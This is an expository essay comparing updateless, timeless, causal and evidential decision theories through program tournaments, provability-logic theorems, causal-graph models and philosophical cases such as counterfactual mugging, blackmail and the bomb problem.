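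Even in the prisoner's dilemma, Masquerade is not the best program against every reasonable opponent. A commenter proposed a simpler program that defects if a short search proves its opponent cooperates, and cooperates if only a longer search proves this. Against an opponent that always cooperates but is hard to analyse, the simpler program cooperates and gets 2, while Masquerade defects and gets 3. The commenter then described a slow version of FairBot that cooperates with the simpler program but not with Masquerade.

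orthonormal also found an opponent that would cooperate with any program it could prove cooperates with FairBot. Masquerade cooperates with this opponent for 2, although it could have defected and got 3.

### Is it timeless decision theory?

orthonormal defends the name "timeless" with a test of Yudkowsky's. A TDT agent cooperates with an opponent if and only if that opponent would one-box with the TDT agent as the predictor. Part III's program is meant to pass this test. By the time of the repair, though, orthonormal no longer thought it appropriate to call the program TDT, which is why it became Masquerade.

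The change of name was right, because the tournament program, unlike the theory Yudkowsky presents, has no causal graph and no probabilities for what it can't deduce. The program is supposed to agree with TDT about Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma, but the tournament can't test it on the smoking lesion. A loss by the program needn't count against TDT, and its successes are at best indirect evidence for the theory.

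Dai raised a different objection in a comment on *Formalizing Timeless Decision Theory*. The program receives a world already divided into itself, another agent and a game made of inert matter, and Dai doubted that the world divides so cleanly. He wrote that orthonormal should at least acknowledge that recognising yourself and other agents is a problem. They discussed it further by email, but Dai didn't think orthonormal had a very good answer.

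Dai's design in *Towards a New Decision Theory* doesn't solve this problem either, since it relies mostly on a "mathematical intuition" that is left unspecified. But in his design the problem is part of making a decision, whereas the tournament's rules remove it.

### The part that never appeared

At the start of Part I, the *Decision Theories* series promises almost explicit versions of causal, timeless, ambient and updateless decision theory, among others. Part III ends by saying that timeless decision theory (TDT) still has trouble with bargaining and falls short of common sense in one notable, unnamed problem. It promises to continue in Part IV.

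There appears to be no Part IV, so the semi-formal analysis never compares UDT with anything. LessWrong's list of posts that link to Part I includes the primer, Parts II and III and a post from June 2013, but no further instalment. In the 2013 post, orthonormal (Patrick LaVictoire) announces a joint paper on cooperation between programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) develops this kind of cooperation using provability logic.

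A commenter on the repaired program sketched an updateless one. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "I follow this policy, and the world's utility is at least u", starting with the highest u. Each search uses a slightly stronger proof system than the one before, so it can confirm that the earlier searches failed. When the program finds a proof, it returns the output that the policy assigns to its input. By Löb's theorem, this works in simple cases where the agent can easily prove what the best policy would achieve. The sketch also treats opponents as part of the world, as Dai wanted. The commenter didn't know how to arrange the proof systems in general when other agents are searching too.

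### A tournament game with a coin

Adding an updateless program to orthonormal's tournament would have required changing the rules. A tournament program reads the code of the game and its opponent and observes nothing else. If only one game and one opponent are possible, choosing an output and choosing a policy are the same thing.

The following game is an illustration based on counterfactual mugging, and isn't orthonormal's. The game tosses a fair coin and shows the result to X, which outputs "pay" or "refuse". The opponent P reads X's code but doesn't see the coin. P promises a prize for heads if it can prove that X pays on tails, and otherwise promises nothing. To make P an ordinary player, the game gives it a point for predicting X correctly when the coin lands tails:

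| Situation | X's payoff | P's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, P promised the prize | $10,000 | 0 |
| Heads, P promised nothing | $0 | 0 |
| Tails, X pays | −$100 | 1 if it promised the prize |
| Tails, X refuses | $0 | 1 if it promised nothing |

Two programs could both look for something simpler to copy, as the timeless program does. One puts the observed coin into the game's code before searching. If the coin is tails, it finds that a program that pays gets −$100 and one that refuses gets $0, so it refuses. It can deduce that P would promise the prize to a program that pays, but the promise is worth nothing with the coin fixed at tails. P deduces that this program refuses, so P promises nothing.

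The other program searches before looking at the coin and averages over both results. As in counterfactual mugging, paying on tails is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. As a sanity check, the program then tries to prove that P promises the prize to X itself. P is trying to prove that X pays, so the two are in the same position as two programs trying to cooperate. If Löb's theorem applies as it did there, both find their proofs. The program then looks at the coin and pays if it shows tails.

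| When X searches | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the coin | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Before seeing the coin | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The programs use the same inference module and reason about P in the same way, so the $4,950 gain comes entirely from not updating. No game in Parts I to III could have isolated this effect.

An updateless program could also behave differently without a coin if it treated its opponent's identity as an observation. orthonormal mentions an opponent, here called a patron, that cooperates with you only if you would cooperate with DefectBot. Suppose X will meet either a patron or DefectBot. If X defects against both, it gets 1 whichever it meets. If it cooperates with DefectBot, it gets 0 from DefectBot but can get 3 by defecting against the patron. That policy is better whenever the prior probability of meeting a patron is above 1/3. An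 updateless program with such a prior would therefore cooperate with DefectBot even after reading its code and seeing that it always defects, which orthonormal's third requirement forbids.

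## What later proofs add

The semi-formal analysis stopped before it reached UDT. Other writers have since proved theorems about programs similar to orthonormal's, and several academic papers have compared decision theories using causal graphs. Giving up updating can matter only if the agent learns something before it acts. How far these results apply to UDT therefore depends on whether they allow for observations, chance, and an agent that doesn't know where it is.

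### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues study a single round of the prisoner's dilemma between programs that read each other's source code. Besides DefectBot, three of their programs matter here:

- **CooperateBot** always cooperates.
- **FairBot**, in this version, searches only in PA. It cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.
- **PrudentBot** cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

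They call a program unexploitable if no opponent ever defects against it while it cooperates. FairBot and PrudentBot both qualify, because each cooperates only after finding a proof that its opponent does, and PA proves no falsehoods. Two FairBots cooperate with each other by Löb's theorem, as Slepnev had shown in an unpublished draft. The paper's other main theorem is that PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. With the payoffs used earlier, the two programs earn:

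| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Barasz and colleagues argue against seeing FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot as a virtue, as some readers may. They give the example of someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and infect people. The virus could have mutated and made her much sicker but didn't, so the two could be described as playing a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus always cooperates. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

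PrudentBot distinguishes CooperateBot from FairBot by checking how each treats DefectBot. Like Masquerade, it needs a system stronger than PA to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot has to check how its opponent treats a third party. Suppose X considers only how its opponent treats X, and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot then finds the proof and cooperates, so X can't distinguish it from CooperateBot and must cooperate with CooperateBot too.

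The paper calls these programs "modal agents". Their choices depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts against them and against some simpler programs. The wording of the opponent's code doesn't matter, so two FairBots written in different programming languages still cooperate, as do many pairs that use different proof systems. This is an improvement on CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

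Barasz and colleagues also tried and failed to find a sense in which some modal agent is the best one. If two modal agents ever behave differently, there is a third that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that PA proves cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 from it and PrudentBot gets 1. The patron in the last section is based on the same idea. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with sufficiently slow versions of FairBot. The paper suggests that nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally, but offers no formal way to exclude it.

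None of these theorems tests updating, because each program reads two source codes and makes one choice, the payoffs don't depend on chance, and each program knows which player it is. The theorems concern logical dependence, and a TDT agent, which updates, could accept all of them.

### An agent that looks for proofs about its world

A few months before orthonormal's primer, Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, described a UDT agent precisely enough to prove what it does. The agent, A, is part of a world program, U, which returns a payoff. Both can consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that knows whether any given program will ever finish. With its help, A can find out whether a formal system S, such as PA, contains a proof of a statement, however long the proof might be. A works as follows:

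1. If S proves that A doesn't return some action, return that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, find a payoff u such that S proves "A() = a implies U() = u". If this fails for any action, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first step is Nesov's cure for spurious counterfactuals, which Slepnev calls playing chicken with the universe. To see how it works, take the game that pays $1 for a and $10 for b. From the code of U alone, S proves "A() = a implies U() = 1" and "A() = b implies U() = 10". The naive program's trouble was that it might also prove "A() = b implies U() = 0". Suppose S does prove this:

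- U can't return both 0 and 10, so S also proves that A doesn't return b.
- By its first step, A therefore returns b.
- S has now proved something false.

So if S proves only truths, the spurious statement has no proof, and A compares $1 with $10 and returns b. The same argument shows that A one-boxes and gets $1,000,000 in Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, where U runs A once to determine whether the box is filled and again to determine the payout.

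The drawback of this protection is that S can never prove what A will do. If S proved that A one-boxes, it would also prove that A doesn't two-box, and A would then two-box. Predicting A therefore requires a stronger system than S. In orthonormal's tournament, the predictor fills the box only after proving that X one-boxes. A predictor limited to S would never find that proof for A, so A would get at most $1,000.

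Slepnev's model does better than the tournament on Dai's complaint that orthonormal's programs receive a world already divided into agents and inert matter. A receives the code of U as a whole, without being told where its own copies are. If S can prove that some scrambled program is equivalent to U, A does just as well in the scrambled one. But the second step may fail, because S may not be able to prove what every action leads to. This often happens in games between players whose programs or payoffs differ, and Slepnev didn't claim to have a good solution for those.

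A takes no input, so it observes nothing. The model also leaves out chance, unless someone averages over it when writing U. Counterfactual mugging shows how little the proof says about updating. (The example isn't Slepnev's.) Let A return "pay" or "refuse", and consider two ways to write the world:

| World program | U if A pays | U if A refuses | What A returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over heads and tails | 4,950 | 0 | Pay |
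| Contains only tails | −100 | 0 | Refuse |

The proof that A takes the best action is valid for both rows. UDT's distinctive claim is that an agent who has seen tails should still use the world program in the first row. Slepnev's theorem takes the world program as given, so it can't support or undermine that claim.

### Modal UDT and a theorem about fair problems

Slepnev later rewrote the agent in provability logic, the logic of the symbol □. *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains the translation with a world that pays 10 for one action and 5 for anything else. Let A mean "the agent takes the first action" and U mean "the payoff is 10". The agent takes the first action if PA proves that this leads to 10, and otherwise takes the other one. Its code and the world's code give two equivalences:

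- A ↔ □(A → U)
- U ↔ A

Replacing U with A in the first line gives A ↔ □(A → A). Since "A → A" is provable, A is true, and the agent gets 10. The same method works for any finite number of actions and outcomes, and a computer can in principle do the calculation without an oracle.

The general version, modal UDT, ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. It starts with the best one and looks for a proof in PA that some action leads to it. If it finds one, it takes that action, and if not, it tries the next-best outcome. If it finds no proof for any outcome, it takes a default action.

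This version doesn't need a separate chicken rule to get the $1 and $10 game right. A spurious proof that b pays nothing can't stop it from choosing b, because it looks for proofs of $10 first and finds the natural one for b. There can't be a spurious proof that a pays $10, because this version would act on it and receive $1, and PA would then have proved a falsehood.

Fallenstein proved that for every "provably extensional" problem, there is a true statement φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent can get. A problem is provably extensional if one can prove in provability logic that any two agents who take the same action get the same outcome. A large class of problems meets this condition, which is a strict version of the idea of a fair problem.

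In the proof, φ is the list of what each action actually leads to. With φ as an axiom, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best available outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop earlier, because that would require a proof of something false.

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* removes most of the worry that the theorem is a trick because φ contains the answer the agent needs. It shows that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory on a provably extensional problem if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the other theory does there and what outcome results. A comment on the post adds that φ needn't mention the problem, because a strong enough axiom about the consistency of PA always suffices. So modal UDT doesn't need to be given the answer if its proof system is strong enough, but how strong it must be depends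 on the problem.

### Problems that defeat it

No fixed amount of strength is enough for every fair problem. For any modal decision theory T, we can build a game whose payoffs depend on what T would do in that same game. An agent gets $9 for taking the same action as T and $10 for taking a different one. The game is fair because the payoff depends only on the agent's action, yet T gets $9 while some program that always takes the same action gets $10. Fallenstein formalised this "evil" problem in provability logic, following an argument that another LessWrong writer had made in words. Randomising doesn't reliably help, because a variant of the game offers three or more actions and rewards whichever one T is least likely to take.

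The evil problem doesn't contradict the optimality theorem. Modal UDT with PA loses on its own evil problem, but modal UDT with a strong enough system wins there and loses on a different one. The loss also probably doesn't count against T. Another *agent* does better, but T could not have done better by acting differently, because the game would have computed that choice too and paid $9 for it. A commenter on a similar case thought the winner had merely been able to think for longer than the loser and was no wiser.

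The theorem also leaves out some problems that look ordinary. It covers games in which the world runs the agent and responds to what it does, but not games in which something in the world searches for a proof about what the agent will do. It therefore covers Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem but not orthonormal's.

LaVictoire found a pair of games that no modal decision theory can both win. The agent wins the first game if PA proves that it takes action a, and the second if PA proves that it doesn't. Each game is winnable, since a program that always takes a wins the first and one that never takes a wins the second. But a modal decision theory's action depends on the game only through the results of proof searches. If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed and the theory would act the same way in both games. Winning both would require PA to prove that the theory acts differently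 in them, which would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove that.

Playing chicken can also mislead an agent. Suppose action *b* always pays $5, and action *a* pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent won't take *a*, in which case it pays nothing. A program that always takes *a* gets $10. Modal UDT, which has something like the chicken rule built in, can prove that if it takes *a*, PA has proved that it won't. It concludes that *a* pays nothing, so it takes *b* and gets $5.

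Modal UDT has no inputs, knows where it is in the world, and only ranks outcomes, so it cannot weigh an even chance of $10,000. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) works with agents that maximise expected utility, and sketches results for several versions of UDT on "tiling", the conditions under which an agent keeps its properties over time. Earlier work on tiling required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, which Löb's theorem made difficult. Whether an agent would keep its decision rule is a separate question from whether that rule earns more than CDT or EDT.

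### Choosing by policy while still updating

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses two ways to work out what would follow from an act the agent doesn't take. One uses proof search and the other uses graphs. Causal graphs handle chance and observation more easily than proofs do, and some work using them comes closer to testing what is distinctive about UDT.

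Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider an agent that acts, observes the result, and acts again, for a fixed number of steps. A hidden state of the world influences both what it observes and what it does. Let h be everything that has happened so far, a the next action, and π the agent's plan for later steps. The theories differ in the probability they use for the next observation, e:

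- **Action-evidential:** P(e given h and a)
- **Policy-evidential:** P(e given h, a and π)
- **Causal:** P(e given h and do(a)), where do(a) means setting the action from outside, so that it is no evidence about the hidden state

Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening to set all the later actions gives the same probabilities as intervening to set only the next one, so causal decision theory has no separate policy version.

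The three theories were programmed and run on five problems. Two use a version of the smoking lesion in which a parasite makes people fond of cats, so stroking a kitten, though pleasant, is evidence of infection.

| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One-boxes | One-boxes | Two-boxes |
| The same, with a contract against two-boxing on sale for $300,000 | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Doesn't sign, one-boxes | Signs if the prediction is still to come, then one-boxes |
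| The same, with a chance to look in the box first | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't look, one-boxes | Doesn't care about looking, two-boxes |
| Kitten | Doesn't stroke it | Doesn't stroke it | Strokes it |
| Possible kitten later, with a doctor who can cure the infection for a fee | Sees the doctor, wouldn't stroke it | Skips the doctor, wouldn't stroke it | Sees the doctor, would stroke it |

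In the last problem, the policy-evidential agent treats the fact that it would leave a kitten alone as evidence that it isn't infected, so it skips the doctor before any kitten has appeared. Evaluating whole policies makes the agent do worse here because it extends the evidential mistake to acts the agent may never perform.

The chance to look in the box matters more for UDT. A plan to look and then one-box would be as good as not looking, if the agent could carry it out. But the policy-evidential agent still conditions on h and considers only plans that it would later follow, so it avoids looking, like the EDT agent who paid $1 to stay ignorant. An agent that chooses by policy but still updates misses the gain that UDT's supporters promise.

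Everitt and colleagues judge decision theories by which agent ends up with the most utility, and find that neither CDT nor EDT always wins. They leave out UDT because, they say, it had so far "eluded explicit formalization". That was fair for agents that observe things, but Slepnev's agent had already been formalized explicitly in its narrower setting.

### Separating updating from dependence

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) does include updateless theories. A mechanised graph has an extra node for the rule that governs each variable. For the agent's decision, D, this node is the decision rule, R, which specifies what the agent would do for each observation. An accurate prediction depends on R, not D, which avoids a contradiction in the transparent-box problem. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on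 seeing a full box. If it forecast the agent's actual choice, an agent that one-boxes only on seeing an empty box would make any forecast wrong.

A theory that updates chooses D and conditions on its observations. An updateless theory chooses R and conditions on nothing. Either kind can be evidential, causal or "functional", which means causal in a graph whose arrows also represent logical dependence. That makes six theories:

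| Theory | Expected utility it maximises | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Given D and observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Given do(D) and observations | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
| Updating FDT | As CDT, with logical arrows | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Given R | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
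| Updateless CDT | Given do(R) | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| FDT | As updateless CDT, with logical arrows | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

In the transparent-box problem, the result depends only on whether a theory updates. All three updateless theories one-box and expect $990,010, while the three that update expect $11,000. (The paper's footnote omits $1,000 from its sum for the second figure, but its total is correct.) MacDermott and colleagues therefore attribute FDT's success there to its updatelessness, not its view of causality. In the twin problem, the result depends on how the theory links the agent to its twin. Neither player observes anything, and the paper points out that updatelessness can't affect a choice between twins in any game of that form. The same is true of FairBot and PrudentBot's game.

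Newcomb's problem fits less neatly, because the agent observes nothing before choosing and so has nothing to update on, yet CDT two-boxes and updateless CDT one-boxes. They differ because "updateless" covers two changes here, and the one that matters is choosing R instead of D. MacDermott and colleagues say it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which that change alone makes a difference, but Newcomb's problem, which is in their own table, seems to be one.

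It also explains why this paper finds a gain from evaluating policies causally, although Everitt and colleagues proved that there was none. The earlier paper sets the agent's future actions, which the predictor never sees, while this one sets the rule R, which the predictor reads. A two-boxer will object that the predictor has already read her rule by the time she chooses, so nothing she does now can set it. The graph doesn't refute this objection, because it only shows what follows if choosing counts as setting R.

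MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only in cases like the smoking lesion, which some philosophers consider ill-defined. The updating versions of EDT and FDT also disagree about XOR blackmail, which fits the earlier explanation that EDT loses money there because it updates. Updateless EDT is also easier to apply than FDT, which still has no method for estimating the probabilities it needs. For updateless EDT, one can estimate them by watching agents who follow different rules, and for updateless CDT, by assigning rules at random.

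Counterfactual mugging isn't among the paper's examples, but it fits the same kind of graph, in which Omega's prediction depends on R and the agent observes the coin. Agents following any of the three updateless theories pay, and agents following the other three refuse. So even a causal agent pays Omega if it chooses its rule using the prior, which means the gain doesn't require logical dependence.

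These graphs cover observation and chance but not self-location, because the paper considers agents that make a single decision. The self-location theorems of Cooper and colleagues also suggest that adding a clever rule for self-locating beliefs to CDT may not be enough. For any general rule of the type they define, there are problems where the rest of the world behaves almost exactly like a copy of the agent, and CDT still permits every policy that mixes all the options, good or bad.

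### A theorem in favour of CDT

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proves an optimality result for CDT from different assumptions about the problem. It assumes that agents have accurate models of their situation and that an agent's theory affects its payoff only through the act it chooses. Under these assumptions, EDT and CDT each recommend one act for all cases of a given problem, and no theory that does this has a higher expected payoff than CDT. A third theory, PDT, does at least as well as any other because it picks the best act for each individual case, given all the background factors that affect the payoff.

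The proofs allow for chance but not for uncertainty about one's location. They also exclude the cases in which UDT and its rivals differ. In Newcomb's problem, two agents with different theories can perform the same act and find different amounts in the opaque box, because the predictor responded to how each was disposed to choose.

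## What a comparison of payoffs can establish

CDT comes out best if a comparison includes only problems in which an agent's theory affects its payoff through the act it performs. UDT comes out best if the comparison also includes problems like Nesov's. Both calculations can be correct, so they can't settle which theory is right without some further argument. The usual argument for UDT has three premises:

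1. The problems in the comparison are fair.
2. In those problems, agents that follow UDT get more than agents that follow CDT or EDT.
3. If a theory's followers get more in fair problems than its rivals' followers do, it is the better account of rational choice.

The second premise mostly holds if "get more" is meant ex ante, with exceptions such as the CDT minority that out-earned the UDT majority in Dai's mixed population. Most of the disagreement is about the other two premises.

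### Which problems count as fair

A decision theory shouldn't be judged worse because someone has decided to punish its followers. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a person who offers FDT agents only bad options and CDT agents great ones, and no theory could protect its followers from that. Yudkowsky, in *Fair problem class*, therefore calls a problem fair if payoffs depend only on agents' choices and policies, not on the algorithm that produces them. For example, it is fair to pay $10 to anyone who chooses X, but unfair to pay only agents who chose X because it comes before Y in the alphabet.

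This still leaves open which parts of a policy may affect the payoff, and Arbital gives two answers. For a TDT agent that updates, the payoff may depend only on what the agent does given the observations it actually makes. For a UDT agent, it may depend on what the agent would do given any observation. With the assumption from the CDT theorem, that makes three classes, each wider than the one above it:

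| Payoffs may depend on | Examples | Theory it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The act performed | Fire insurance | CDT |
| Also copies or predictions of what the agent does, given what it observes | Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma with a copy | TDT |
| Also what the agent would do if it observed something else | The hitchhiker, the transparent boxes, counterfactual mugging | UDT |

Counterfactual mugging belongs only in the widest class. In Dai's program for it in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the prize for one result of the coin toss depends on a prediction of what S would return if given the other result, an input S never receives in that run.

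The choice of problem class determines much of the ranking before anyone calculates a payoff. As in the urn example, updating doesn't lower the agent's payoff when its answer to an observation matters only in worlds where it makes that observation. If each world also contains just one observation, TDT can't do worse than UDT. The numbered copies don't meet this second condition, because one world contains both observations. The wider class includes problems where TDT does worse.

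The wider class has a good claim to be fair, since it treats any two agents with the same policy alike. But causal theorists want fairness between acts rather than between policies. Schwarz points out that they won't accept even Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Defenders of EDT will say the relevant dependence is evidential, and by that standard EDT often does better than FDT. Schwarz knows of no independent definition of fairness by which FDT always wins.

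Demski, commenting on a critique of FDT, avoids the word "fair" by using single-player extensive-form games. These are trees of chance events and choices, and a strategy assigns a choice to each state of information the player might be in. A payoff in such a tree can't depend on the player's theory, so there are no unfair problems to exclude. UDT selects the strategy with the highest expected value over the whole tree. It drops the usual requirement that the strategy also be best from each later point onwards. Demski identifies that requirement with what CDT recommends. This formulation makes the first premise precise for a single player, but whether to drop the requirement is what UDT's supporters and causal theorists disagree about.

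### Scoring a program before it plays

orthonormal's tournament has a similar problem with the third premise. A contestant submits a program before seeing any opponent, and there are enough rounds for luck to even out. A program's score per round is therefore its average payoff, weighted by how often each situation comes up. This is the quantity in McAllister's formula, with frequencies in place of the prior. A UDT agent maximises it by definition if its prior matches the frequencies and it correctly works out what follows from each policy.

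Consider 1,000 rounds of the coin game from the section on the timeless program, with 500 heads and 500 tails. An organiser could score the two programs in either of these ways:

| Program | Total winnings | Effect of its choice each time the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pays on tails | $4,950,000 | −$100 |
| Refuses on tails | $0 | $0 |

The last column holds fixed whatever was already settled when the program chose. A causal theorist would call this the better test, because it measures the effects of the program's choices. Scoring by total winnings can show which policies earn more, which isn't always obvious in advance. But it gives someone who rejects the ex ante standard no reason to accept it, because the scoring rule already includes that standard.

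UDT's defenders can reply that anyone who builds an agent faces the same choice as a contestant. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) study decision theory to help align smarter-than-human machines with human interests, and they argue that neither CDT nor EDT describes a procedure such machines should approximate. A designer has to pick a program before it interacts with anyone, so she has good reason to care about its average results.

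Many causal theorists agree about the designer. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, who favours CDT, discussed the point in a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. She too thinks that CDT can recommend committing to EDT before a prediction is made, but that this doesn't make one-boxing right afterwards.

Demski, like Yudkowsky and Soares, counts this gap against CDT, since an FDT agent would choose to keep following FDT. That is an attractive feature, but it is not enough to make a theory correct, because an agent following the rule "do whatever you did last time, and never change this rule" would also keep following it.

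The designer's position also doesn't support all of UDT. She uses everything she knows when she builds the agent, so if she has already watched Omega's coin land tails, she will build one that refuses to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, replies that this depends on what the parent knows. If long-dead predictors had filled the boxes and he didn't know what was inside, he would hope his daughter followed EDT or FDT. If he did know and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT. The argument therefore gives a natural date for a machine's prior, the time when the machine was built, but no date for a person's.

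A designer may also ignore a problem because no machine will ever face it, as Barnett notes in his Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*. Someone describing ideal rationality can't use that defence. Barnett presents his own proposal, a policy-based version of CDT that does not condition on certain observations, as an account of ideal rationality. UDT's supporters often say the same of UDT, so they have to answer strange cases too.

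### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Philosophers were arguing about the third premise long before LessWrong existed. David Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* gave the dispute its name, from the question a one-boxer asks a two-boxer who claims to be smarter. In 2012, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price set out the challenge in steps: one-boxing has the higher average return, everyone can see that it does, and CDT therefore commits its followers to an option they can foresee will do worse.

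Causal theorists usually reply that the one-boxers were offered more money. They think the fair comparison is between people with the same amount in the opaque box, and in that comparison the two-boxers always do better.

Lewis holds that the predictor richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, so it is no surprise that they end up rich. He explains that there can be no mirror-image problem in which a predictor rewards people he expects to be irrational by EDT's standard. If the predictor convincingly announces that he rewards people in advance for a certain choice, making that choice becomes good news about your wealth, so EDT recommends it. EDT can't lose this kind of contest, for much the same reason that UDT can't lose a tournament scored on average winnings.

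An agent who follows EDT can lose money when she learns something before choosing. In a 2008 example by Frank Arntzenius, the Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells a bettor named Mary whether she will win it. Whether she hears that she will win or lose, the Red Sox bet then looks $1 better, so if she follows EDT she always backs the Red Sox and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argues that a CDT agent would back the Yankees and win an average of 70 cents a game, though Ahmed and Price dispute the example. Mary loses because she compares the bets after hearing the prediction. If she had picked one team to back in every game before hearing any predictions, she would have picked the Yankees.

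*Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the debate as a conversation between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe reminds Erica of another contestant, Fred, who faced a choice like the transparent-box problem. People like Fred, who leave the smaller prize, usually end up richer than EDT agents, who take everything they can see. If Erica objects that Fred had more money in front of him, she is giving the same reply Chloe gives to Erica's challenge that one-boxers end up richer.

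UDT's supporters don't have this difficulty. They can ask "why ain'cha rich?" about Newcomb's problem, the transparent-box version and Mary's bets, because a UDT agent does well in all three. Anyone who thinks average wealth shows which theory is right therefore has a strong reason to choose policies by the prior, and an evidentialist who updates has to explain why the standard applies only to the original Newcomb's problem.

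But Chloe eventually rejects the standard. She concludes that rational agents are the ones who create more wealth in the long run, whether or not they end up with more. Two-boxers always add $1,000 to what they would otherwise have had. By this measure, someone who pays Omega after tails seems to destroy $100. Some philosophers think the debate ends in deadlock, and more calculation is unlikely to resolve it because the two sides already agree about the payoffs.

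### Blackmail and an unhappy father

Schwarz supports his objection with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it became known, and a blackmailer will reveal it unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that nothing like this will ever happen to you again. According to FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this advice insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

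The objection applies to UDT too, but only if the blackmailer makes very few mistakes. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, and that the blackmailer misjudges payers and refusers equally often, with probability e. On average, a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000e dollars and a policy of paying costs 1 − e dollars. A UDT agent therefore refuses only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in a million times, and would pay the dollar to an ordinary blackmailer.

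Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their verdicts from neutral premises. He would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however those problems arose, and thinks that selfish CDT agents generally do better by that test. He accepts that a designer might care about how often her agent gets blackmailed, but suggests that she could deal with this by changing what the agent wants, since a proud CDT agent who would rather be ruined than give in also refuses blackmail.

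Caring about other people has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. In Schwarz's version, twins each serve 5 years if both confess and 1 year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and her twin serves 10. If one of them minds her twin's years in prison as much as her own, CDT tells her to stay silent, because the twins serve a total of 10 years if she confesses, whatever her twin does, and either 2 or 10 if she doesn't. Such an agent would still two-box, but Schwarz thinks that problems like Newcomb's almost never occur in a world like ours. If he is right, a designer could get most of UDT's practical benefits without UDT, but only by giving the agent values that aren't purely selfish.

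In another of his cases, an FDT agent knows that having children would make him miserable. But his father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A UDT agent with the same values would do so too. Give a childless life a utility of 10, a miserable one 1 and never existing 0, and suppose that the fathers' choices were just like the sons':

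| Son | Father | Son's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Follows FDT | Followed FDT | 1 |
| Follows CDT | Followed FDT | 10 |
| Follows CDT | Followed CDT | 0, because he was never born |

Schwarz compares the first two rows and concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives. But the happy son exists only because his father followed a different theory. If we compare families in which everyone follows the same theory, FDT does better. The case is less damaging to FDT than it looks, though it shows how much the result depends on what the comparison holds fixed.

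### Bomb

MacAskill's best-known case involves a choice between two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor would have put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right, and she left a note saying that she did. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the only person left in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your behaviour again.

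FDT recommends Left, even though you can see the bomb. MacAskill thinks this is worse than any of the strange advice CDT or EDT gives. The recommendation breaks a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the act with the highest payoff when you are certain what each act will bring.

UDT's answer depends partly on what the predictor's simulation of you sees, which, as Dai notes in a comment, MacAskill doesn't specify. If the simulation sees no bomb, it takes Left, as anyone would, so a real bomb can be there only because the predictor made a mistake. What you do on seeing a bomb then has no influence on whether there is one, so UDT recommends Right.

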